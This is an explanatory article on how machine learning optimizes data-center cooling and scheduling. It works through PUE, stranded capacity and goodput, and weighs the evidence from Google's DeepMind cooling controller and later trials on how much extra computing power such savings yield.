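# AI optimization of data-center operations as a source of AI compute

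## What a compute fleet delivers and where capacity is lost

AI optimization of data-center operations is the use of machine learning to get more useful output from computers a company already owns. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that DeepMind's neural networks had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40%. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent of the same name had found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

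Such gains interest people who follow AI progress because computing power is one of the main inputs to training AI models, and new capacity is slow to build. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, who run data centers at Meta, call electric power the most significant bottleneck for AI sites, ahead of chip supply, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). An operator who gets more computing from a site's fixed power supply adds capacity without waiting for another site. How much there is to gain, and how much of it could go into training the most capable models, depends on where capacity is lost.

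### The parts of a fleet

A fleet is all the machines one operator runs across its data centers. Google's data centers used 42 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), an average of about 4.8 GW. One percent of that is 48 MW, roughly a third of the power of the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe.

That site has a 150 MW power supply and holds 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. It has five buildings of about 30 MW each, and each building has four halls. Each hall has three main switchboards, which distribute grid power to the racks through smaller boards and panels. Each device along the way has its own power limit. A typical main switchboard can carry around 3 MW, of which Meta's planners allocate 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical systems. The 2.7 MW is the IT power, meaning the electricity that reaches the computing equipment,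 excluding cooling and electrical losses. Nearly all of it turns into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers use additional electricity to remove that heat.

The computing equipment comes in two main kinds. General-purpose servers provide processor (CPU) time and memory, and they run most of an internet company's services, from search to email. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. An AI site needs both. Meta's site has storage machines and CPU servers next to the GPU racks to store the training data and prepare it fast enough to keep the accelerators supplied.

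A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machine. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free CPU and memory to meet the job's request. A poor choice leaves stranded resources, which the white paper *AlphaEvolve* defines as capacity left free on a machine that cannot take more jobs because it has run out of another resource. For example, a server might have 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. Eight jobs that each need 4 cores and 32 GB would fill its memory but use only half its cores. The other 32 cores would be powered and paid for, but no job could use them until one of the eight finished. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* adds that spreading jobs thinly over many servers leaves few servers empty, and operators need empty servers for system updates and very large jobs.

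### Useful compute as a product

Useful compute is the part of installed computing capacity that does work somebody wanted and kept. Since capacity can leak away at several points between the grid connection and the finished job, it helps to write it as a product:

**Useful compute = site power ÷ PUE × share of the IT power budget in use × share of machine time assigned to jobs × share of that time whose progress is kept × work per unit of energy**

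The industry body The Green Grid introduced power usage effectiveness (PUE) in 2007. PUE is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so the minimum is 1.0, at which no energy would go to cooling or losses. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put the industry average at 1.52. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, from Google, reports 1.09 for Google's fleet over the past twelve months, with individual campuses ranging from 1.04 to 1.15. A site with 100 MW from the grid would have about 66 MW for its computers at the industry average and about 92 MW at Google's fleet-wide PUE.

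When a site's total power is capped at every moment, its annual average PUE understates how much capacity it loses in hot weather. In *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026) simulated a well-run liquid-cooled site without evaporative cooling, in Virginia and in Texas. Its annual average PUE stayed below 1.05, but in the hottest hours PUE often rose above 1.15, for 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. Under a 100 MW cap, that rise cuts the power available to IT equipment from about 95 MW to 87 MW. An operator who buys only as many machines as the site can power in the hottest hours therefore has unused power in cooler weather.

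PUE also leaves out what happens inside the computing equipment. An idle server's electricity counts as IT energy just as a busy server's does. According to Donnellan and colleagues, 79% of operators collect PUE figures, but only around 42% of those with access to the data collect server utilization for sustainability purposes. Outsiders therefore know least about the middle factors of the product.

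The first is the share of the IT power budget in use. Operators plan for peaks, but machines seldom all peak together, so part of the budget goes unused most of the time. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes training as using nearly all the power set aside for it, while inference, the running of finished models for users, leaves more unused. Operators usually respond with power oversubscription, which means installing more equipment than the supply could feed if all of it ran at full power at once, and slowing down unimportant jobs when the total nears the limit. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites a reported gain of 9–25% in oversubscription from such a system at Google. Spare power is also hard to move around inside a building. Ardestani and colleagues found that racks of different kinds load the switchboards unevenly, and the power path with the least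 headroom determines how far they can raise the power limit for all the accelerators in one large training job.

The next factor is the share of machine time assigned to jobs, which both stranded resources and administrative rules lower. For general-purpose servers, it makes more sense to count cores and gigabytes than whole machines. *DeepShare* (2026) followed a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. Each group of users had a fixed monthly quota. Groups submitted work in bursts during the day and hit their quotas, and capacity then sat idle until the next busy period. Average GPU utilization over the week was 19.8%.

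A cluster may produce little even when all its accelerators are assigned to jobs. A job can hold an accelerator while the chip waits for data, or compute for hours and lose the result in a crash. Engineers account for both losses with goodput, the share of accelerator time that produces progress that is kept. The difference between assigned time and goodput matters when evaluating claims about better scheduling. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) points out that assigning more of a cluster's GPUs does not necessarily increase the jobs' effective output.

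Published utilization figures rarely separate these two losses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days on a GPU cluster where compute utilization averaged 29%, even though multi-GPU jobs waited a median of two days to start. This is good evidence that long queues and idle hardware can coexist, but it doesn't show the size of either loss, because a cluster-wide average combines unassigned GPUs with assigned ones that do little. The estimates that *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* collects from other work range from 5% to 50%, which is too wide a range for planning. These clusters also differ from a site where a single training run occupies tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks.

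The last factor, work per unit of energy, depends on chips and code. Ardestani and colleagues credit the GB200 with twice the performance per watt of the H100, the Nvidia chip it replaced. The AlphaEvolve white paper describes a better way of dividing up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. The change made that code 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Data-center operations affect the other factors.

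The boundary is not perfectly clean, because an operating decision can change the work done per unit of energy. Meta's engineers, for example, chose their accelerators' power limit to maximize total performance, calculated as the number of chips that fit within the site's power budget times the performance of each chip at that limit. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W. Lowering the limit to 1,000 W leaves its memory speed unchanged, and at 800 W its memory is 15% slower. Arithmetic slows down too, but by a smaller percentage than the power falls. Total performance was highest at 80% of maximum power, with more chips on the site and each running somewhat below its best.

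### A 100 MW site

Suppose a site is allowed to draw 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.10. Its machines use 85% of the IT power budget, jobs occupy 90% of machine time, and 90% of that time produces progress that is kept. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements, though the PUE is close to Google's and to the ratio in Meta's planning figures (3 MW divided by 2.7 MW is 1.11).

| Step | Value | Power remaining | Lost at this step | Largest possible gain from this step alone |
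|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 100 MW | 100.0 MW | – | – |
| Divide by PUE | 1.10 | 90.9 MW | 9.1 MW | 10% |
| Share of IT power in use | 85% | 77.3 MW | 13.6 MW | 18% |
| Share of time assigned | 90% | 69.5 MW | 7.7 MW | 11% |
| Share of progress kept | 90% | 62.6 MW | 7.0 MW | 11% |

About 63 MW goes into useful work. The rest, more than a third of the power the site pays for, is lost, even though no single value in the table looks bad.

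Because the factors multiply, a relative improvement of 1% in any of the three shares raises the result by 1%. Raising the share of IT power in use from 85% to 85.85% takes the result from 62.6 to 63.2 MW, and so does raising the share of time assigned from 90% to 90.9%. An operator can therefore improve whichever share costs the least to raise by another 1%. Improving all three shares by 1% raises the result by slightly over 3%, because the gains compound.

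But none of these shares can exceed 100%. If all three reached it, the site would put 90.9 MW into useful work, 45% more than before. With a PUE of 1.0 as well, it would reach 100 MW, about 60% above the original level. No controller can exceed this on the same site with the same chips and code, and real systems would stay well below it because operators deliberately keep spare capacity for failures and sudden demand. Work per unit of energy has no such nearby limit, since moving from the H100 to the GB200 doubled it.

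The formula relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the factors are independent, which is not quite true. An idle machine draws less power than a busy one, so the same idle hour can lower both the share of power in use and the share of time assigned, and a calculation from measured values must avoid counting it twice. The second assumption is that power is what limits the site's computing. A megawatt saved on cooling adds computing only if there are machines to use it.

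### Useful compute and effective compute

People often confuse useful compute with effective compute, which forecasters of AI progress use to mean physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that produces an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, the effective compute of every training run that adopts it doubles. Useful compute doesn't change, because the same machines are busy for the same hours on work that somebody wanted.

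The influence in the other direction is weaker. A fleet that wastes less time performs more physical computation. If the extra computation goes into training, effective compute for training rises in the same proportion, but it does not change if the extra goes into serving search results or storing video. The faster Gemini code counts as a physical gain because it let the same chips do the same arithmetic in less time.

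### Why operators look for learned control

Engineers have tuned cooling plants and schedulers by hand for decades, and the case for handing some of this work to a learning system rests on three features the problems share. First, the settings interact. Evans and Gao explain that cooling equipment, the way people run it and the weather affect one another in nonlinear ways that formulas and intuition often miss. They add that nobody can write rules for every situation, and that a model tuned for one data center may not suit another with a different layout. Second, measurements are plentiful. Google already had records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and other readings from thousands of sensors, and DeepMind's researchers could train models on these without building anything new. Third, a computer can calculate a score to optimize. For cooling, the score was the future PUE. For scheduling,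 the AlphaEvolve team tested candidate rules in a simulator loaded with past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. With a score of this kind, a learning system can try far more options than an engineer can, most of them without touching a running machine.

An easily computed metric can be the wrong one to optimize. A controller trained to lower PUE is not scored on whether the servers it cools are doing any work, and a scheduler trained to raise the share of assigned time may fill a cluster with jobs that sit waiting for data. Success in simulation is also weaker evidence than success in a real data center. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-center control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. The exact counts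 may be off because a single coder worked from abstracts, but the imbalance is large. Operators are also wary of giving AI control. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 71% would trust a trained AI system to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures, even within ranges fixed in advance.

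## How AI controls data-center cooling

In August 2018 Google announced that an AI system was directly adjusting the settings of cooling equipment in several of its data centers. An earlier version, from 2016, had only recommended settings to operators.

A large data center typically cools its servers with air and cools the air with water. Fans in air handling units blow hot air from the server racks across coils carrying cold water. The warmed water flows to a central plant, where a chiller (a refrigeration machine) moves the heat into a second loop of water. Cooling towers then release the heat outdoors, mostly by evaporation. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chiller's compressor and cool the water with outside air alone.

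Each machine's best setting depends on the others. Colder water from the towers takes more fan power, but it makes the chillers more efficient. A second chiller may save energy or waste it. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, measured this at a commercial plant. At a cooling load of around 200 tons, two chillers used more electricity than one, and at 800 tons they used less. (A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW.)

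Operators control a cooling plant through setpoints, the target temperatures, flows and pressures that local controllers maintain. In most plants, engineers use experience and basic physics to write fixed rules that determine the setpoints and which machines to switch on. A learned controller can replace those rules while the local controllers stay in place.

### From advice to direct control

Google's announcement of the 2016 system describes three groups of neural networks. One predicted future PUE, which the system tried to lower. The other two predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system used these forecasts to check that its recommendations would stay within operating limits. Operators then reviewed the recommendations and carried them out themselves. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 Google paper by Lazic, Lu and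 colleagues, reports that DeepMind improved PUE by changing the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for injecting chilled water.

The operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but they found that following it took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the automatic version that resulted. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

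1. Thousands of sensors send a snapshot of the cooling system to DeepMind's software in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software discards combinations that it has low confidence in and combinations that would break a safety limit.
4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data center.
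5. The local control system checks the settings against its own limits and applies them.

Gamble and Gao do not explain how the software calculates its confidence. The method that Luo and colleagues published gives a good idea of how it could work. They worked at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, and they describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. They train several neural networks on the same records, but each network starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. The networks tend to agree about situations that the records cover well and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. For each possible action *a*, the controller takes the mean of their predictions, μ(*a*), and the standard deviation, σ(*a*), and applies two rules:

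- Discard *a* if μ_c(*a*) + α·σ_c(*a*) is above the limit for any constrained reading *c*, such as a water temperature.
- Among the actions left, choose the one with the lowest μ_E(*a*) + α·σ_E(*a*), where *E* is energy use.

The controller scores 100,000 candidate actions in each cycle. The constant α sets how heavily it penalizes disagreement among the networks' predictions. With a high α, it will choose an action with slightly higher predicted energy use if the predictions agree more closely. In some cycles, chosen at random, it reverses the sign of this penalty to favor actions with more disagreement, because trying them produces data the records lack.

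This similarity is also the best public evidence on whether DeepMind's controller used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from the results of its actions which ones work best over time. Neither of Google's announcements uses the term. They describe networks that make predictions and a search for the best action, which an engineer could also call model-based optimization. Luo and colleagues call their similar system reinforcement learning. It retrains every day on the results of its own control and uses the updated predictions to choose better actions. The two systems may still differ in how they handle uncertain actions. Gamble and Gao write that Google's system eliminates them, and do not mention trying any on purpose.

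A bad setting could overheat thousands of servers, so DeepMind's engineers gave the controller eight safeguards. Gamble and Gao discuss uncertainty estimation, two-layer verification and human override at some length. They give the other five a line each, and the purpose of some of those is inferred from how they work.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The software drops actions it has low confidence in | Settings whose effects the networks cannot predict well |
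| Two-layer verification | The cloud software checks each action against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checks it again | A dangerous command that slips past one set of checks |
| Constant communication | The cloud software and the data center stay in continuous contact | Control based on old readings, or a lost connection that nobody notices |
| Continuous monitoring | The system watches for violations of the safety limits | A violation that goes undetected |
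| Automatic failover | A violation switches the plant to a neutral state | A violation that continues until a person steps in |
| Smooth transfer | The plant moves gradually from one controller to the other | Sudden changes in the equipment during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Conventional automation takes over when the AI is off | A plant with no working controller |
| Human override | Operators can leave AI control at any time | An AI decision that staff cannot reverse |

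The engineers also kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed. They accepted smaller energy savings in return for safety and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### What Google's figures measure

Besides the 40% cut in cooling energy, Google reported that the 2016 system reduced PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1.0, by 15%. Overhead also includes electrical losses, which cooling control does not change. The two figures imply that cooling made up a little under 40% of the overhead. For example, at a PUE of 1.10, cutting overhead by 15% would lower PUE to 1.085 and the site's total energy use by about 1.4%.

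Engineers strengthened the test by turning the recommendations on and off at a live site, which let them compare the same plant with and without them. But the announcement shows a graph for only one "typical day" and does not report how many days the test lasted or how much the savings varied. It also describes the saving as "up to" 40% in one place and as a consistent 40% in another. Google said an upcoming publication would explain how it built the system.

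The 2018 figures use a different measure, the electricity needed per ton of cooling. Gamble and Gao report that the automatic system did 12% better than the historical baseline when it launched and around 30% better nine months later. This measure is fairer than total energy when the servers' heat output changes, but it still depends on the weather, because removing a ton of heat takes less electricity when it is cold outside. Gamble and Gao mention no correction for weather. They also don't say whether the baseline included the period when operators were following the 2016 system's advice, so readers can't add the 30% to the earlier 40%.

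They attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. That is plausible, but other causes may have contributed. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month average from September 2017 to July 2018, so a winter entered the average during that period, and one of Google's operators praised the system for taking advantage of winter conditions. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during a trial of their controller, and they suggest more data, software fixes made during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for optimization as possible reasons.

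Neither of Google's results comes from a controlled, peer-reviewed study. Google's announcements are good evidence that the system worked on live equipment and saved energy, but weak evidence for the size of the saving across Google's fleet, since neither gives the number of data centers that used the system. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, write that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The paper by Lazic and colleagues contains no such criticism, and it credits DeepMind with showing that machine learning can improve PUE.

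### Live trials with published methods

Lazic and colleagues tested a different kind of controller at a large Google data center, one that managed the air handling units on the server floor rather than the chillers and towers. Each of the many dozens of units already had its own hand-tuned PID controller, a standard device that corrects a reading according to its distance from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate, and the data center needed an extra layer of software to rebalance them.

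The researchers replaced this arrangement with model-predictive control. A model forecasts how temperatures and air pressures will respond to a sequence of fan speeds and valve positions, and an optimizer looks for the cheapest sequence that keeps them near their targets. The controller carries out only the first step, takes new measurements and plans again 30 seconds later. This constant replanning limits the damage from errors in the model, which was a simple linear one:

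x[t] = Σ A_k·x[t−k] + Σ B_k·u[t−k] + C·d[t−1], with k running from 1 to 5

Here x stands for the sensor readings, u for the fan speeds and valve positions, and d for conditions the controller can't change, such as the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The researchers varied the fans and valves at random within safe limits for three hours, then estimated the matrices A, B and C from the resulting data.

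The researchers also trained a model on a week of records from the old PID controllers. It had 56 times as much data as the model from the three-hour experiment but controlled the floor less efficiently, averaging 117.9 on their cost index in comparable conditions, against 110.2. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records held little information about other settings. This is a general problem for learned cooling control, because operators' existing logs come from controllers that rarely depart from their usual settings.

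Lazic and colleagues' main test compared one day of the new controller with a week of PID control. They used only the data in which temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, about 74% for each controller, and grouped it by water temperature and server load. The score that the new controller minimizes was 17.9% lower. Jadhav and Liu cite this number as a cost reduction, but the score only approximates cost. In dollars, the new controller was 6% cheaper when it had the same kind of temperature target as the PID controllers, and 9.3% cheaper when it directly controlled the temperature of the cold aisle, where servers draw in their air. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

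A peer reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* objected that the paper neither compared its new controller with DeepMind's earlier system nor explained why it could not. The review was made public by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper. The published version also lacks the comparison, but Lazic and colleagues describe their work as complementary because the two systems control different parts of the cooling loop.

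Luo and colleagues designed a more careful comparison, though neither of their two sites was a data center. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept to the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as the rule-based controller did.

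This design accounts for weather and load much better than a before-and-after comparison. Its main weakness as evidence about data centers is that it was used in commercial buildings. Demand for cooling there changes with the number of people inside, whereas Luo and colleagues describe the load in a Google data center as relatively stable. Their controller also had to manage several chillers at once, which Google's did not. It is hard to say whether these differences would raise or lower the savings.

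*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main live result from a data center outside Google. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller only on past operating records, without a simulator or experiments on the running plant. Zhan and colleagues chose it because controllers trained in simulators are hard to use in real data centers. They write that most sites still rely on PID controllers that staff tune by hand and run conservatively to avoid overheating. Jadhav and Liu report that the method saved 14–21% of energy in a production data center. This result is in some tension with Lazic and colleagues' finding that old PID records make poor training data. The two findings could both hold if a method built for such records can extract more from them, or if the records at that site were more varied.

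Meta's engineers built a simulator that reproduces the cooling and thermal behavior of its data centers and tested control policies there, because one miscalculation in a live data center could lead to a loss of power (Meta, 2022). According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a controller trained in simulation has managed airflow since 2021. In one pilot region, it cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged over various weather conditions. The 20% covers only the fans, so the percentage saving on cooling energy as a whole must be smaller unless the other equipment improved by as much.

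### Digital twins and liquid cooling

Simulators like Meta's have developed into digital twins, which are models of a particular site that engineers calibrate with its own measurements. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the twin in use after the controllers are trained. Sensor readings keep updating the twin while the data center runs. The controllers propose actions, the twin simulates each one, and the software adjusts any that would break a limit. An engineer can review the best action before it reaches the equipment. The design is partly motivated by concern about trust, and they cite surveys in which the share of respondents confident in AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

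The researchers tested the approach in simulation, on a digital twin of a real data center. A controller that adjusted only the air handling units used 3.08% less energy than conventional rules based on industry standards. One that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. It made the water colder, so the chillers used more energy, but the pumps and fans saved more than that. The twin's estimate of total cooling power was off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the size of the larger saving. Some of that error would cancel out when comparing two controllers in the same twin. But the researchers calibrated the twin on historical data, so it may be less accurate for a new controller that uses settings rarely found in that data.

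Liquid cooling carries heat away in fluid that flows through the racks, and operators are adopting it for AI hardware that is hard to cool with air. Jadhav and Liu modeled the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using 47,186 readings taken at ten-minute intervals during 2023. Frontier's pumps ran at roughly fixed speeds, moving about 200 kg of water per second in winter and 350–400 kg in summer. Pump power rises with approximately the cube of the flow, so pumping 50% more water than necessary takes about 3.4 times as much power as needed.

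The researchers calculated the savings from three control methods, but no one has tried these methods on the machine. Lowering the flow to the minimum that kept the returning coolant below 42 °C would have reduced the loop's energy use by 20.4%. Adjusting the supply temperature as well would have raised the saving to 30.1%. Also limiting how quickly flow and temperature could change, to protect the pipes and other equipment, would have lowered the saving to 27.8%.

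These numbers may be unreliable. The paper's abstract gives the flow as 2.9 times the safe minimum, but its results give a median of 1.5 times. The researchers checked the model's temperature predictions against measurements, but not its predictions of pump and fan power, which is where the savings come from.

Even if the percentages are right, the amount of energy is small. The pumps and tower fans in the model used 1,814 MWh over the year, an average of about 0.2 MW, to remove 7–12 MW of heat. Saving 27.8% of that energy would be less than 1% of the computer's own power. The savings also didn't require machine learning. The optimizer was a standard numerical method, and the first 20.4% came from a one-line formula.

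### Existing controls and simulated savings

The percentage of energy a learned controller saves depends as much on the old controller as on the new one. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 kW and would use 70 kW under perfect control. A learned controller that closes two-thirds of that gap saves 20 kW, or 20%. If engineers had already tuned the plant to use 80 kW, closing two-thirds of the remaining gap would save less than 7 kW, or about 8%.

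The trials mostly fit this pattern. Frontier's fixed-speed pumps left a lot of energy to save, while the rules based on industry standards in the study by Zhang and colleagues left much less. Engineers tuned Trane's rule-based controllers while preparing the sites for the trials by Luo and colleagues, who expect that their AI controller would have saved more against an average plant. Google's 40% is the obvious exception, since the company described its data centers as already sophisticated. Perhaps the old settings left more room for improvement than anyone realized, or the test conditions suited the AI, but Google's announcement doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

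Savings also depend on how hard the equipment is working. Luo and colleagues found smaller savings in hot weather and at high load, when machines near their maximum capacity leave few choices. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of a tropical data center with savings of 5.5% at partial load and 3% at full load. At Google, however, Lazic and colleagues found that their controller cost more to run than the old ones when the servers were less busy and the incoming water was cool, and that it did better in busier or warmer conditions. The old controllers probably wasted the most under heavy load, when they worked against one another even though the floor as a whole had capacity to spare. Savings therefore depend on how much better the existing controller could have done in the same conditions.

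Results from simulation tend to be too optimistic. An optimizer looks for the settings with the lowest predicted energy use, and some of those predictions will be low only because the model is wrong. Using the same model to measure the saving will not reveal the error. Ullah and colleagues add that simplified assumptions about load are known to inflate simulated performance. A simulated baseline can also be weaker than a controller that staff have adjusted over years. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), from IBM, reported a controller that did 22% better than the one built into its simulator, but the researchers had not yet tried it on a real IBM data center.

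Real plants also have problems that simulators often leave out. Luo and colleagues had to write down 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, many of which facility managers had never needed to state precisely. Some combinations of these limits left the controller with no permitted action. Temperature sensors drifted, and chillers lost efficiency as deposits built up, then regained it after cleaning. Only about 300 new readings arrived each day, yet managers expected the AI to match the old controller within a few weeks. Settings had changed so little in the historical records that early models predicted almost the same result whatever action the researchers entered. The team noticed this only because they tested the models' responses against what cooling engineers would expect.

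Simulated savings are not consistently higher than live ones across studies. The 4.09% that Zhang and colleagues calculated in their digital twin is lower than every overall saving in the live trials, because baselines and equipment differ so much between studies. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which reported energy savings ranged from 2% to 89% for machine learning and from 5% to 90% for simple heuristics. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to run the same controller in a simulator and then on the real plant it models, against the same baseline. Zhang and colleagues list broader testing in real data centers as future work.

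## When power saved becomes extra computing

The trials of learned cooling control measured savings in energy or money. An operator can turn such a saving into extra computing only if electric power is the input in shortest supply. The site also needs servers to use the freed power and wiring to deliver it. Otherwise, the saving only lowers the electricity bill.

*Electricity Price-Aware Scheduling of Data Center Cooling* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) models a controller that runs the chillers harder while electricity is cheap, so that it can switch some of them off when prices rise. In simulations with 14 years of New England electricity prices, cooling cost less with the controller than with two simple rules. The controller could not add any computing, because the researchers held the amount fixed on the grounds that planners expect expensive chips to run continuously.

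Wiring matters because every switchboard has its own power limit. At the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, cooling equipment and servers share the same switchboards, so power saved on cooling becomes available to nearby servers. If a better controller cut each switchboard's 300 kW allowance for cooling and other mechanical systems by 15%, it would free 45 kW, slightly less than the 49 kW that a single rack of 36 GB200 chips needs. Meta could still use the power by letting the installed chips draw more. Each switchboard serves about 1,400 chips, so each chip would get roughly 30 W extra. Raising the chips' limit by 60 W, from 960 W to 1,020 W, improved performance by 2–3%, which suggests a gain of 1–1.5% from 30 W.

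Some of the freed power would also be on switchboards where it is hard to use. More than half of the site's main switchboards had at least 160 kW of planned headroom, but 13% had less than 50 kW. This imbalance strands 5–10% of the power, and moving racks of accelerators to fix it would mean re-laying much of the site's optical fiber. The switchboard with the least headroom limits a training job that spans the site, so saving power on the others does little for that job.

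### From PUE to computing power

IT power equals site power divided by PUE. If the site's power supply stays fixed and the PUE falls, the IT power it can support rises by:

**Gain in IT power = old PUE ÷ new PUE − 1**

This assumes that cooling and electrical losses grow in proportion to the servers' power.

In 2016, Google equated a 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in PUE overhead. An illustrative starting PUE is 1.12, the ceiling that a Google environmental report gives for the company's annual fleet average since 2012. Cutting the overhead by 15% lowers it from 0.12 to 0.102, so the same total power could run about 1.6% more computing equipment (1.12 ÷ 1.102 − 1). A 100 MW site could then run 90.7 MW of computing equipment instead of 89.3 MW. At Meta's power budget per rack, the difference would power 29 racks holding about 1,000 GB200 chips, before counting the switches and support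 servers they need.

If the operator kept the computing fixed instead, the site would draw 1.6 MW less. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI*, from 2016, put typical US electricity prices for companies at $25–40 per MWh, which would make the saving worth roughly $350,000–560,000 a year. That is small compared with the value of 1,000 accelerators. Ardestani and colleagues say that at AI sites in general, buildings and chips cost far more than electricity, so unused power is expensive mainly because of the computing it could have supported.

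Some news coverage mistook the 15% for a cut in total energy. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* reported that Google had cut "datacentre energy by 15 per cent". At a PUE of 1.12, the total would fall by only 1.6%. Even a cooling system that used no electricity could not have saved 15%, because overhead is less than 11% of such a site's energy. Data Center Knowledge was closer when it wrote of "a few percentage points". The larger number may have seemed believable because people often assume that cooling uses a big share of a data center's electricity. Khojaste and colleagues, for example, put it at about 40%, and a 40% cut in cooling energy would then save 16% of the total. But a site where cooling takes that much has a PUE of at least 1.67, far above Google's.

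Google's latest fleet-wide power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.09 over twelve months. The table shows the effect of the same 15% cut in overhead at that PUE, at the illustrative 1.12 and at the industry average of 1.52 that Donnellan and colleagues found.

| Starting PUE | PUE after the cut | Gain in IT power | Gain if overhead fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 (industry average) | 1.442 | 5.4% | 52% |
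| 1.12 (illustrative) | 1.102 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1.09 (Google's fleet) | 1.077 | 1.3% | 9% |

Google's current PUE presumably already includes whatever its AI controllers save, so the 1.3% is the gain from a further improvement of the same size. If the controllers removed 15% of the overhead everywhere and lowered the fleet's PUE to 1.09, the PUE would have been about 1.106 without them. In that case, they raised the power available for IT equipment by 1.5%. This estimate is generous because the 15% came from tests at one site.

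Percentages of overhead make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Google reports in *Driving sustainable innovation for society* that its data centers used 83% less overhead energy in 2025 than the industry average, a PUE of 1.54 taken from a survey. By the formula above, that difference means 41% more IT power from the same supply. This is still a large advantage, but most of it comes from how Google designs, builds and runs its sites in general. An operator with a PUE near the industry average has much more to gain from better cooling than Google does, with or without AI.

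### The hottest hour

A limit on site power applies at every moment, so the number of servers that can always run at full power depends on the highest PUE of the year. Ren and colleagues use simulated figures from a 2026 paper by Wedan Emmanuel Gnibga and Andrew Chien, in which PUE averages roughly 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. A 100 MW supply supports 95 MW of servers at a PUE of 1.05, but only 87 MW at 1.15. An operator who used the average PUE to decide how many servers to install would have to slow or switch off some of them on hot afternoons.

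For the same reason, a controller that saves energy only in winter adds no room for servers. It lowers the annual PUE and the electricity bill, but the site can still support only 87 MW of servers in July. A controller that lowered the PUE from 1.15 to 1.13 only in the hottest hours would barely change the annual average, but it would make room for 88.5 MW of servers, a gain of 1.8%.

The published trials don't establish whether learned controllers save more in hot or cool weather. Luo and colleagues found that savings shrank in hot weather, but Lazic and colleagues found that they grew in warm conditions. Google's 2016 announcement gives no figure for the hottest hours. If its savings came mostly in cool weather, the gain in capacity was smaller than the 1.6% calculated from the average saving.

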